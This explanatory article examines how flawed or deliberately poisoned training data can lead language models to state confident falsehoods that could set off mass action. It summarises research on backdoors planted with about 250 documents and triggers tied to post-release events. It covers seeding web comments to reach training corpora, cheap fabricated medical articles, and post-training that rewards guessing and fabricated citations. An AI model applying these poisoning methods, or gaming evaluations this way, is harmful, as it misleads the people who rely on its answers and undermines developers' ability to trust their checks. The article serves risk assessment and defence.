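# How flawed or manipulated training data could lead AI to spread convincing falsehoods that set off fast, irreversible mass action

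## What is the warning, and what has to happen for it to come true?

Generative AI systems are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or code on request. The best known are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model learns from training data, which is the text, images or other material that its developers collect for it. Some of that material is wrong, out of date or contradictory, and outsiders may also be able to slip falsehoods into it. The warning is that a model trained on bad material could produce a false claim in fluent, confident prose. A great many people or automated systems could then act on the claim within hours or days and do permanent damage before anyone published a correction.

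### How a language model learns and answers

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model processes a very large collection of text, repeatedly assigning a probability to each short piece of text that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the piece that actually came next slightly more likely. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, so if ten thousand pages repeat a myth, the model learns to predict the myth.

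Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of helpful answers and reward it for answers that human raters or other programs prefer. This shapes the model's style, when it declines a request and how readily it responds with "I don't know", though most of its facts come from pretraining.

The finished model can answer from its parameters alone. Many products add retrieval, in which the system looks up documents when it answers and uses them to write its response. The two kinds of answer can look the same to the user. If an error comes from a false web page that the system retrieved, taking the page down may fix it. But a falsehood learned in training is spread across the parameters, so there is no single entry to delete.

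A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Models can hallucinate for statistical reasons even when their training data are clean, so a false answer from a chatbot is not by itself evidence that bad data caused it.

### Flaws, accidental and planted

Training data can be inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent. Inaccurate data contain false claims, such as that an astronaut on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. Incomplete data lack important information. Data collected up to March, for example, cannot include a drug recall from June. In a severe case, called a data void, so few reliable documents exist on a topic that unreliable ones dominate. Inconsistent data contradict each other. Pediatricians once told parents of allergy-prone infants to hold back peanuts for years and now favour introducing them early, and both recommendations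 are still online. Because each was the standard view in its day, this flaw is harder to filter out than a plain error.

All of these can arise by accident, but someone can also cause them deliberately through data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change a model's outputs or actions. A poisoner may want the falsehood to appear in every answer on a topic, or may plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

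Misinformation is false information that someone spreads without intending to deceive, while disinformation is false information that someone spreads in order to deceive. The same claim can therefore change category as it passes from one person to another. Someone who plants a lie about a vaccine in training data is engaged in disinformation, but a worried parent who gets the lie from a chatbot, believes it and forwards it to the school's group chat is spreading misinformation. A propagandist who uses a sound model to write lies is also producing disinformation. That is a real danger, but it falls outside this warning because it doesn't depend on flawed training data.

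### The five links

An invented case shows what the warning requires. Suppose millions of people take a certain blood-pressure tablet.

1. The data are flawed. A cluster of web pages confuses the tablet with a similarly named drug that regulators withdrew.
2. The model states a falsehood. Patients ask about the tablet, and the model answers that regulators have withdrawn it and that they should stop taking it today.
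3. People or systems believe it. Some patients don't check, and neither does the software that reorders stock for a pharmacy chain. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.
4. Many act at once. Hundreds of thousands of patients stop within days. Some asked the same model and got the same wrong answer, which is a correlated error: one mistake that many people or models make because they share a source. Others stopped because their neighbours did, which is how an information cascade works, with people copying earlier choices and ignoring their own information.
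5. Nobody can undo the action before the correction arrives. The regulator issues a denial on the fourth day and most patients restart their tablets. A few have already had strokes.

An action is irreversible, in this sense, if its main harm remains after the error behind it is corrected. This depends on how soon the action causes lasting harm and how long it takes to correct the false statement effectively. If a million people share an invented quotation from a film star, the correction can take a week and little harm is done. But trading software that sells on a false headline may complete the sale before a person has read the headline.

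Most false answers from chatbots stop early in this sequence. The user ignores the answer, or only one user acts on it, or many act on it and then undo the harm.

### What the odds depend on

The chance of the whole chain is the product of five numbers, provided they are the right five:

P(chain) = P(data flawed) × P(falsehood stated | data flawed) × P(believed | both of these) × P(mass action | all of these) × P(irreversible | all of these)

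The upright bar means "given that". Each factor after the first is the chance that a link holds if every earlier link has held. The formula is exact, but filling it in with overall averages can give a wrong result because it treats the links as independent.

The figures below are invented to illustrate a pattern. Suppose that a tenth of the topics where a wrong answer could do harm come up during a crisis, when people are frightened and in a hurry.

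| Link | In calm times | In a crisis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on the topic are flawed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model states the falsehood | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| People believe it | 20% | 60% | 24% |
| Many act at once | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Harm outruns correction | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| Product of the column | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 67 | 1 in 5,000 |

The probability per topic is about 1 in 660, calculated by multiplying the probabilities separately for calm and crisis, then weighting each product by how often that state occurs. Multiplying the averages instead gives about 1 in 5,000, nearly eight times too low, because a crisis that makes people credulous also makes them act together and act fast. Once people have believed the falsehood, it is more likely to have arisen in a crisis, so the conditional probability of mass action is 13 percent rather than 5.9 percent, and that of irreversibility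 is 48 percent rather than 14 percent.

Dependence can also lower the odds. High stakes can make belief less likely, because somebody about to do something drastic may phone a doctor or a bank first. With a thousand such topics, each with an independent 1-in-660 chance, the odds of at least one disaster would be about 78 percent. If all thousand instead came up in the same period, either calm or crisis, those odds would fall to about 12 percent, but a crisis would bring around fifteen disasters together.

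This arithmetic doesn't hold at all if someone poisons the training data deliberately, because the topic is then no longer random. The attacker can pick one where people are easily convinced and action is hard to reverse, and can try to time the attack for a week when conditions are already bad.

### Where the chain appears in catalogues of AI risk

Real numbers for these links would be better than invented ones, and researchers have tried to list and rate AI risks systematically. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the largest list, a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, now holds more than 1,700 risks taken from 74 earlier frameworks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team searched the literature, asked experts for missing works and coded each risk as its original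 source presented it. One set of codes records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Another sorts the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

The links in the chain are spread across those subdomains. The table pairs each link with the closest subdomain, using shares from the version of the database with 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

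| Link | Nearest subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed data (if planted) | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 7% | 37% |
| False statement | False or misleading information | 3% | 37% |
| Belief | Overreliance and unsafe use | 4% | 32% |
| Mass action | Multi-agent risks | 3% | 5% |
| Irreversibility | None | – | – |

The warning fits the subdomains only loosely. No subdomain is devoted to accidental errors in training data, although biased data come up under unequal performance across groups. "Multi-agent risks" covers AI systems that set off failures in one another, and its definition doesn't include crowds of people. The subdomain on pollution of the information ecosystem describes personalised falsehoods that split people into separate bubbles, whereas the warning depends on a great many people receiving the same falsehood. Deliberate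 deception falls under disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale.

The percentages show how often framework writers mention a risk, and so where their attention has gone, but not how likely the risk is. Slattery and colleagues found that the sources placed 62 percent of risks after deployment and only 13 percent before it, the stage where flawed training data belong.

### What the experts were rating

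The main source on likelihood is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues, 2026), a survey that used the same 24 subdomains. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which panellists answer, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, panellists spread 100 percentage points of probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030.

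Assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, the panel gave false or misleading information a mean severity of 3.44 out of 5, the fifth highest of the 24 risks, and estimated a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophic harm (95 percent interval 8.9 to 18.1). "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm that is harder to quantify, such as global democratic collapse. With cost-effective safeguards, the estimated chance was between 5 and 10 percent.

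That number covers every route from an AI system's inadvertent falsehoods to harm, fast or slow, so it isn't the probability of the warning coming true. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that panellists may have pictured different routes to the same threshold, and the written comments support this. One expert argued from scam losses and the cost of misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Losses of $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years without any sudden mass action. The same expert also imagined a single viral AI-generated post about a country's trade balance provoking enormous tariffs, which is much closer to the chain of events in the warning, though it doesn't involve training data. Another panellist thought the extra harm would be limited because people already take in so much misinformation from ordinary sources.

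The figure may also be too high. Only 71 panellists claimed expertise in false information, and people may worry most about the risk they study. When all 272 chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, false information did not make the top five, although deliberate disinformation came third. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, and they note that in earlier forecasting research, domain experts gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records did. They expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated but did not estimate the joint probability of several risks. The survey therefore has no figure for poisoning, overreliance and cascading failure occurring together, which is roughly what the chain would need.

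Work on step-by-step pathways leaves a similar gap. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) complained that writers on AI catastrophe rarely spell out how one event would lead to the next, and drew flowcharts for six risks, including biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Misinformation is not one of the six, and Chin assigned no probabilities. The wording in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), is closer to the warning. They define intolerable risk to include severe harm from "unintended consequences arising from a chain of related events", and AI-generated misinformation is one of their three case studies. They judged its effects already severe but arguably not yet intolerable. However, they focus on where to set limits and offer no definitive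 estimates of likelihood.

A 2022 law required the US government to assess six threats to civilisation, and researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, did the analysis. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reported that an asteroid big enough to devastate a country strikes about once in 100,000 years, but they called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain". They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of its likelihood or consequences. Thin evidence doesn't show that AI is safe, and they listed the destabilising of social, economic and governmental systems among the possible results. But their table of countermeasures marks response and recovery for AI as "not applicable", because the pathways and outcomes were too uncertain to plan for.

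## How do flawed training data produce confident false statements?

RAND's researchers found little evidence about how an AI catastrophe would unfold, but the first two links of this chain are better documented. Computer scientists have proved that language models must produce falsehoods under certain conditions, trained small models on contradictory biographies to see which version they repeat, and measured how often commercial models get facts wrong. Missing facts, contradictions and common errors tend to produce different kinds of false answer. This matters for the warning about mass action because users who each get a different wrong answer are unlikely to act together.

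### Facts that are missing or rare

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates on three tries, none in the autumn, when Kalai was born.

Their explanation compares two tasks. One is to write true statements, and the other is to sort statements that somebody else has written into valid and invalid. Writing only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting, because anyone can turn a model that writes into a model that sorts. They take the probability that the model assigns to a statement and call the statement valid if the probability is above some cut-off. So if the training data give no way to tell true birthdays from false ones, a model that fits those data can't write only true ones. The bound is:

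err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement from the pretrained model is an error.
- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on the sorting task ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half the test statements come from the training distribution, which contains only valid ones, and half are random picks from E. The cut-off is a probability of 1/|E|.
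- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the cut-off and the total that the same statements have in the training distribution.

The sorting can go wrong in two ways, and each forces the model to generate errors. If a false statement lands above the cut-off, the model gives it a probability of more than 1/|E| and will sometimes produce it. If true statements land below the cut-off, they carry some share of the training distribution, and a calibrated model puts the same share of its own probability below the cut-off. Each true statement there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest must fall on false statements. Adding the two contributions gives the bound. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up only half of the test.

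Suppose one person's birthday is absent from the training data. E contains the 364 wrong dates, and V contains the right date and "I don't know". A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364. It therefore marks every date as invalid, which is wrong only for the true one, so err_iiv is 1/2. Nothing lies above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5 percent, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

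A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the formula, because such a model puts all its probability on a reply that the training data never give to this question, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. But Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is above zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its score on the training objective. Successful pretraining therefore drives δ towards zero, which leads to errors.

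The proof assumes error-free training data, and with real data one would expect more errors.

Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will hallucinate birthdays. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20 percent. Similarly, if 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training data are about someone whose birthday appears only once, then roughly 20 percent of similar questions will be about people whose birthday doesn't appear at all. A pretrained model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20 percent of all birthday questions. It may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once, which serve only to estimate how many others are missing.

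This bound is approximate because the full theorem, which holds with 99 percent probability, subtracts three terms from the once-seen share: 2/|E|, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and δ, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million birthday statements, the first two terms remove about 2 points and leave 18 percent. With one million, they remove more than 12 points, and the guarantee falls below 8 percent. The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the data helps predict the answer. That assumption is fair for birthdays but less so for whether a drug is safe, because a model can draw on what it has learned about related drugs.

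Experiments show that models answer less accurately about facts that are rare in their training data. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained twelve small models on Wikipedia and indexed every passage that mentions a given person, place or thing. On a standard quiz, the models correctly answered 66 percent of the questions whose subject and answer often appear together in Wikipedia, but only 7.4 percent of all questions. Those models have at most a billion parameters, so their low overall score is weak evidence about commercial chatbots. However, the gap was nearly the same for SmolLM-1.7B, a somewhat larger model trained on far more text, which scored 73 percent on the frequently paired facts and 14.9 percent overall.

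Out-of-date training data often contain plenty of support for an old answer, so the model can give it without guessing. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, give the example of a model that names Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services, although Matt Garman took over in June 2024. Correcting an outdated fact inside a model is difficult. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms*, report that the best editing method for one small model was 99.7 percent accurate on the edited fact itself, but 6.9 percent accurate on questions that needed the new fact as one step in a longer inference. A developer could correct the name of a company's founder, and the model could still name the old founder's university when asked where the founder studied.

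A model that answers from its parameters is least reliable on new, thinly documented facts, which are often the ones that matter most in an emergency. But its guesses tend to differ from one another, as the three birthdays did, so they are unlikely to set off mass action.

### Versions that contradict each other

Online sources often contradict each other, even on simple questions. Liu and Roth cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which Google searches returned conflicting evidence for 25 percent of unambiguous factual questions.

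Web pages from 2020 name Boris Johnson as the British prime minister, and pages from 2022 name Rishi Sunak. Ye and colleagues explain that pretraining usually takes no account of date or source, so it makes both names more likely. When a user asks who the prime minister is, the model may pick at random between answers of similar probability, or it may give the one that occurred most often. If 70 percent of the pages name Johnson, a model that samples in proportion gives the outdated name to seven users in ten, and a model that always picks the most likely answer gives it to all of them.

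Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked inside models for both versions of a contradicted fact. They wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half of these people had two biographies, identical except that they disagreed about a university or an employer. The researchers further trained four small models, with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, on the collection. For comparison, they trained a copy of each model on only one biography of each person.

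A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can read off which word each layer would predict if processing stopped there. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the predictions of the conflicted model and its twin grew steadily more certain until about layer 40. The twin's prediction then settled, while the conflicted model's became less certain as a rival answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern near their final layers.

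Each of the four models ended up giving the second version for roughly half of the people with two biographies, as expected if neither version had an advantage. When Pham and colleagues amplified the components that contributed most to the other version, the answer flipped in 84 to 99 percent of the fictional cases, depending on the model, and in 48 to 78 percent of cases with contradictions about real subjects. They tentatively conclude that the model stores the versions in separate circuits and gives the version whose circuit the prompt activates more strongly.

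Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they added the contradictions after pretraining, and that conflicts that build up naturally may behave differently. Still, the experiment helps explain why contradictory training data doesn't reliably lead to a hedged answer. The model can become less certain internally and still name a single university, and the wording of the question can determine which one it names.

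Models trained on conflicting claims don't necessarily learn the better-supported one. Li and colleagues (2024), cited by Pham and colleagues, found that such models tend to adopt claims from formal, well-written text with few spelling mistakes. This tendency may be sensible on average, but it also favours falsehoods that look official.

### Errors that the model learns as facts

A model trained on inaccurate data learns a common myth the same way it learns a common truth. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out." They note that post-training removes some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. However, developers can only target errors that somebody has noticed.

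When a fact is missing from the training data, a model that answers anyway is guessing. Its probability spreads over many answers, so a second attempt often gives a different one. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each question twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed, which reduced errors in all four. A learned mistake, such as a myth that nearly every page repeats, would probably pass this check because the model would give it both times. The model would also give it to most users who ask, and so might other models whose developers collected the same pages. A single widespread error in the data therefore poses a greater risk of sudden mass action than many gaps do.

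AI-written text can make both problems worse when it ends up in training data. Suppose 60 percent of the pages on a topic repeat a myth. If models write new pages in the same proportions, the myth's share stays at 60 percent on average. But if they always give the most common version, every new page contains the myth. If those pages make up half of the next training set, the myth's share rises to 80 percent, and another such round raises it to 90 percent.

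When successive models train on one another's output, they lose the less common parts of the original data, including rare facts. Researchers call this model collapse. In a simplified calculation, each new model learns only from text the previous one wrote, the collection stays the same size, and each model reproduces frequencies perfectly except for random sampling error. A fact that appears once then has a 37 percent chance of vanishing in the first generation and a 73 percent chance of being gone after five. A fact that starts with ten copies has only a 4 percent chance of being lost within five generations. After a fact has vanished, a model asked about it has to guess, and the guess may enter the next collection as ordinary text.

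The calculation is a worst case, because developers can keep the older, human-written pages. If they do, the true version stays in the training data alongside invented versions that contradict it. Either way, the process takes several generations of models, so it can't cause a sudden event by itself, but it could leave many models with the same error before one happens.

### How uncertainty turns into a confident guess

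A pretrained model's probabilities can indicate how reliable its answers are. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, so about 70 percent of the answers it gave a 70 percent probability were right. Post-training could in principle teach a model to use these probabilities to express doubt honestly, but their 2025 paper argues that the usual way of grading models discourages this.

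Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has a 10 percent chance of being right on each of 100 questions scores about 10 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They suggest stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent sure, and the same 100 guesses would score about −800.

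Their 2026 *Nature* paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and was wrong on more than three quarters. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. A company that chooses models by accuracy alone will therefore choose o4-mini, the model that guesses more often.

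Training on human preferences may also make models more likely to produce confident false statements. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), it rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

That argument is about incentives and doesn't establish whether the rewards actually cause the guessing. Naboulsi (2026) tested this on citations in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registering the hypotheses before any model saw a question. "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. The 900 questions covered law, science and medicine. A third had a well-known correct source, a third had a real but obscure one, and a third had none. All twelve models had publicly downloadable parameters, and they included versions from before and after post-training.

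The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8 percent before post-training to 56.7 percent after it. Asking for sources in the prompt raised fabrication in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Adding three more models reduced the difference to 41.5 points, and the one base model among them fabricated more when asked for sources. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

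However, Naboulsi's main predictions included that if rewards drive fabrication, the increase should be greatest where faking is most tempting, and it wasn't. Ordinary obedience could also explain the results, since post-training teaches models to do what users ask, and a model asked for sources produces something that looks like sources. Only one person checked the labels, and the automated judge sometimes failed to find real works, which inflated some of the rates. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

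Common tests reward guessing, and fabrication rose sharply with post-training in the models in Naboulsi's experiment. It's plausible that rewarding guessing caused this rise, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

### How often models are wrong, and where the errors come from

The 2026 *Nature* paper also gives a rough idea of how leading models perform on obscure facts, such as the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA and told them how the scoring worked. With a penalty equivalent to 3 points for each error, all four had negative totals, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. This means each model got more than a quarter of the questions it chose to answer wrong. Since the questions ask for isolated details, rare or missing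 training data are a likely explanation.

Figures for later models are less certain because they are second-hand. The blog Live in the Future reports "hallucination rates" of 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Since GPT-5.5 reportedly got 57 percent of all questions right, its 86 percent is presumably the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining. That would mean it answered about 37 percent of all questions wrongly.

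Models sometimes make errors even when they have the facts they need. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models with descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, plus a fact that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models without web search. The models often chose the wrong scientist even though they answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own.

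A second set of 500 questions dealt with everyday life. An example of this type is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. DeepSeek's model got 36.4 percent of the set wrong, Claude 16.2, GPT 8.8 and Gemini 3.6. These questions are designed to trick models, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

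Hu and colleagues attribute such mistakes to lopsided training data. Texts that mention a short distance usually go on to recommend walking, and this common association overrides the rarer one that fits the question. Under their theorem, the odds of the wrong answer grow with the ratio of the common association's frequency to the rarer one's. The theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance, which they expect to hold mainly when the two cues rarely appeared together in training. If they are right, bad data and bad reasoning can't be cleanly separated, because a collection of entirely true sentences can teach a misleading shortcut.

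Other errors have little to do with flawed data. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step before answering, spelled the word out and found one. The researchers assume that the two models had similar training data, in which case R1's step-by-step method explains the difference.

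Retrieval reduces errors but introduces others. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools gave fabricated answers 17 to 33 percent of the time, despite first searching a database of case law. A system may find the wrong case, or find nothing useful and guess. It can also find the right document and disregard it. Liu and Roth describe work showing that models favour retrieved evidence that agrees with what they have already learned, so a falsehood from training can persist even when the search returns correct information.

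None of these tests traces a false answer back to particular training documents. Gottesman and colleagues can look up every passage that one of their small models was trained on, but they note that such records are rarely available for pretraining data. When a commercial chatbot makes a false claim, people outside the company usually can't tell whether the claim came from a bad page in the training data or was a guess.

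## Can someone plant a falsehood in a model on purpose?

Researchers can plant a known falsehood in a model's training data and check how it affects the model's answers. Several groups have done this since 2024 and have repeatedly made models favour false or harmful claims. Most of these models were much smaller than commercial ones, and it's still unclear how well a planted falsehood persists after post-training or when the training data also includes accurate text on the same topic.

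### How many documents it takes

Earlier studies measured poison as a percentage of the training data. Large models looked fairly safe by that measure, because even a tiny percentage of their training text is more than most attackers could supply. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*).

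They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is the short piece of text a model predicts at each step. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight set-ups. They tested each set-up with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

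Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured the effect using perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training.

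The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016 percent of its data. For the 600-million-parameter model, the share was 0.0035 percent. If the large model had needed the same share as the small one, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents.

This result is alarming, but it doesn't show that 250 documents can plant a lie, because the backdoor only produced gibberish, which wouldn't persuade anyone. A backdoor may also need few documents because its trigger phrase never occurs in the clean data, so nothing there trains the model to respond to it differently. A lie about a common vaccine, by contrast, has to compete with a huge number of accurate pages. Souly and colleagues say they explored only a narrow set of backdoors, and they leave open whether more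 complex behaviour needs more documents.

A backdoor with an obscure trigger is also a poor way to cause mass action, because hardly anyone would type the trigger. But Souly and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the trigger was a mention of events after the model's release. A backdoor of that kind could in principle stay hidden during testing and then activate for many users at once when a crisis began.

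The same team planted a second backdoor, which made Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. This backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text. Simulated safety training, which taught the model to answer German questions in English, almost removed it.

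That last test favoured the defenders, because the training countered the exact behaviour the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't target it so precisely. Still, Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they never demonstrated a complete attack that survives realistic post-training.

### Getting past the filters

The poison also has to reach the training data in the first place. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard most of it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment under somebody else's web page would get through. They swapped planted text for real comments in archived pages, so they posted nothing on live websites. Three conditions have to hold:

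- The page has a comment section. This was true of 3.4 percent of about 182,000 sampled pages.
- The comment survives when software converts the page to plain text. About 71.9 percent did.
- The page then passes the filters for length, language and quality. About 5.5 percent did.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13 percent. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final collection would have to try to poison about 190,000, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. They also tested advertisements, which failed because the archived page doesn't include the advertisement's text.

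Their estimate could be too high. They detected comment sections in stored pages, which doesn't show whether the live site would block a bot, and they tested only one set of filters. The comparison with Souly and colleagues is also rough. Planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about a thirtieth as much poisoned text as the 250 documents in the earlier experiment.

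Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. The same researchers found that this rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning. A plausible falsehood may therefore get through data preparation more easily than the nonsense used to establish the 250-document figure.

### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a collection of training text, by replacing some of it with false medical articles written by an older OpenAI model. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system whose researchers led the work, one fabricated study was about the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

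The articles cost less than $100 for 50,000, averaging 600 tokens each, according to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. The team trained models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters on different amounts of them, and people reviewed hundreds of the passages the models generated for harmful content.

The smallest share of poisoned training tokens that made a significant difference was 0.001 percent. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the result for vaccines, where 2,000 poisoned articles, or one million of 100 billion tokens, led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that more than 7 percent of answers were harmful at 0.001 percent, and that more than 10 percent contained wrong information at 0.01 percent. Models trained on clean data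 also give some harmful answers, so the poisoning accounts for only part of those totals.

Alber and colleagues then tested the models on the usual benchmarks for medical AI, and the poisoned models did as well as the clean ones. A developer who relied on those scores would have had no warning. A model can be wrong about one vaccine and still pass a general medical exam, so a good exam result is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the data.

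According to Kowatek, the researchers estimated that a similar attack on a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and still cost less than $100. That estimate assumes the required share of the data stays constant as models grow. If Souly and colleagues' finding about triggers also held for medical claims, 2,000 articles might be enough, but neither study tested this.

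The $100 also pays only for writing the articles. If they reached the training data at the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would need to try about 30 million pages. Publishing the articles on the attacker's own websites could be easier, but the odds of inclusion would be different.

Alber and colleagues tried three ways to undo the poisoning, but none significantly reduced harmful content. They instructed a poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant abstracts from a database of 23 million, and trained it further on about 16,000 medical questions and answers. But the models hadn't been through the post-training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and use documents, so the first two remedies might work better on a commercial assistant.

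### Checking answers against known facts

Alber and colleagues had more success checking the model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as pairs of concepts joined by a relationship. The graph they used held 416,302 facts about 21,706 medical concepts. Suppose a model writes that aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke, which is bleeding in the brain. GPT-4 extracts the claim as "aspirin, treats, hemorrhagic stroke", and a second program searches the graph for the closest matching concepts and relationship. If the graph doesn't contain that combination, the check flags the passage.

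The check caught 91.9 percent of harmful passages, and 80.3 percent of the passages it flagged were harmful. The supplement also gives an overall accuracy of 78.1 percent. Together, the three figures imply that about 71 percent of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged more than half of the harmless ones, which makes the first two figures less impressive than they look.

In ordinary use, far fewer answers would be harmful. If 7 percent were harmful and the check made errors at the same rates, about nine in ten of its warnings would be false alarms. Hospital staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings. The method also treats whatever is missing from the graph as suspect, so it could flag a genuine drug recall issued that morning. It could still serve as a first filter that sends flagged answers to a slower, more careful check.

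### False claims that need no trigger

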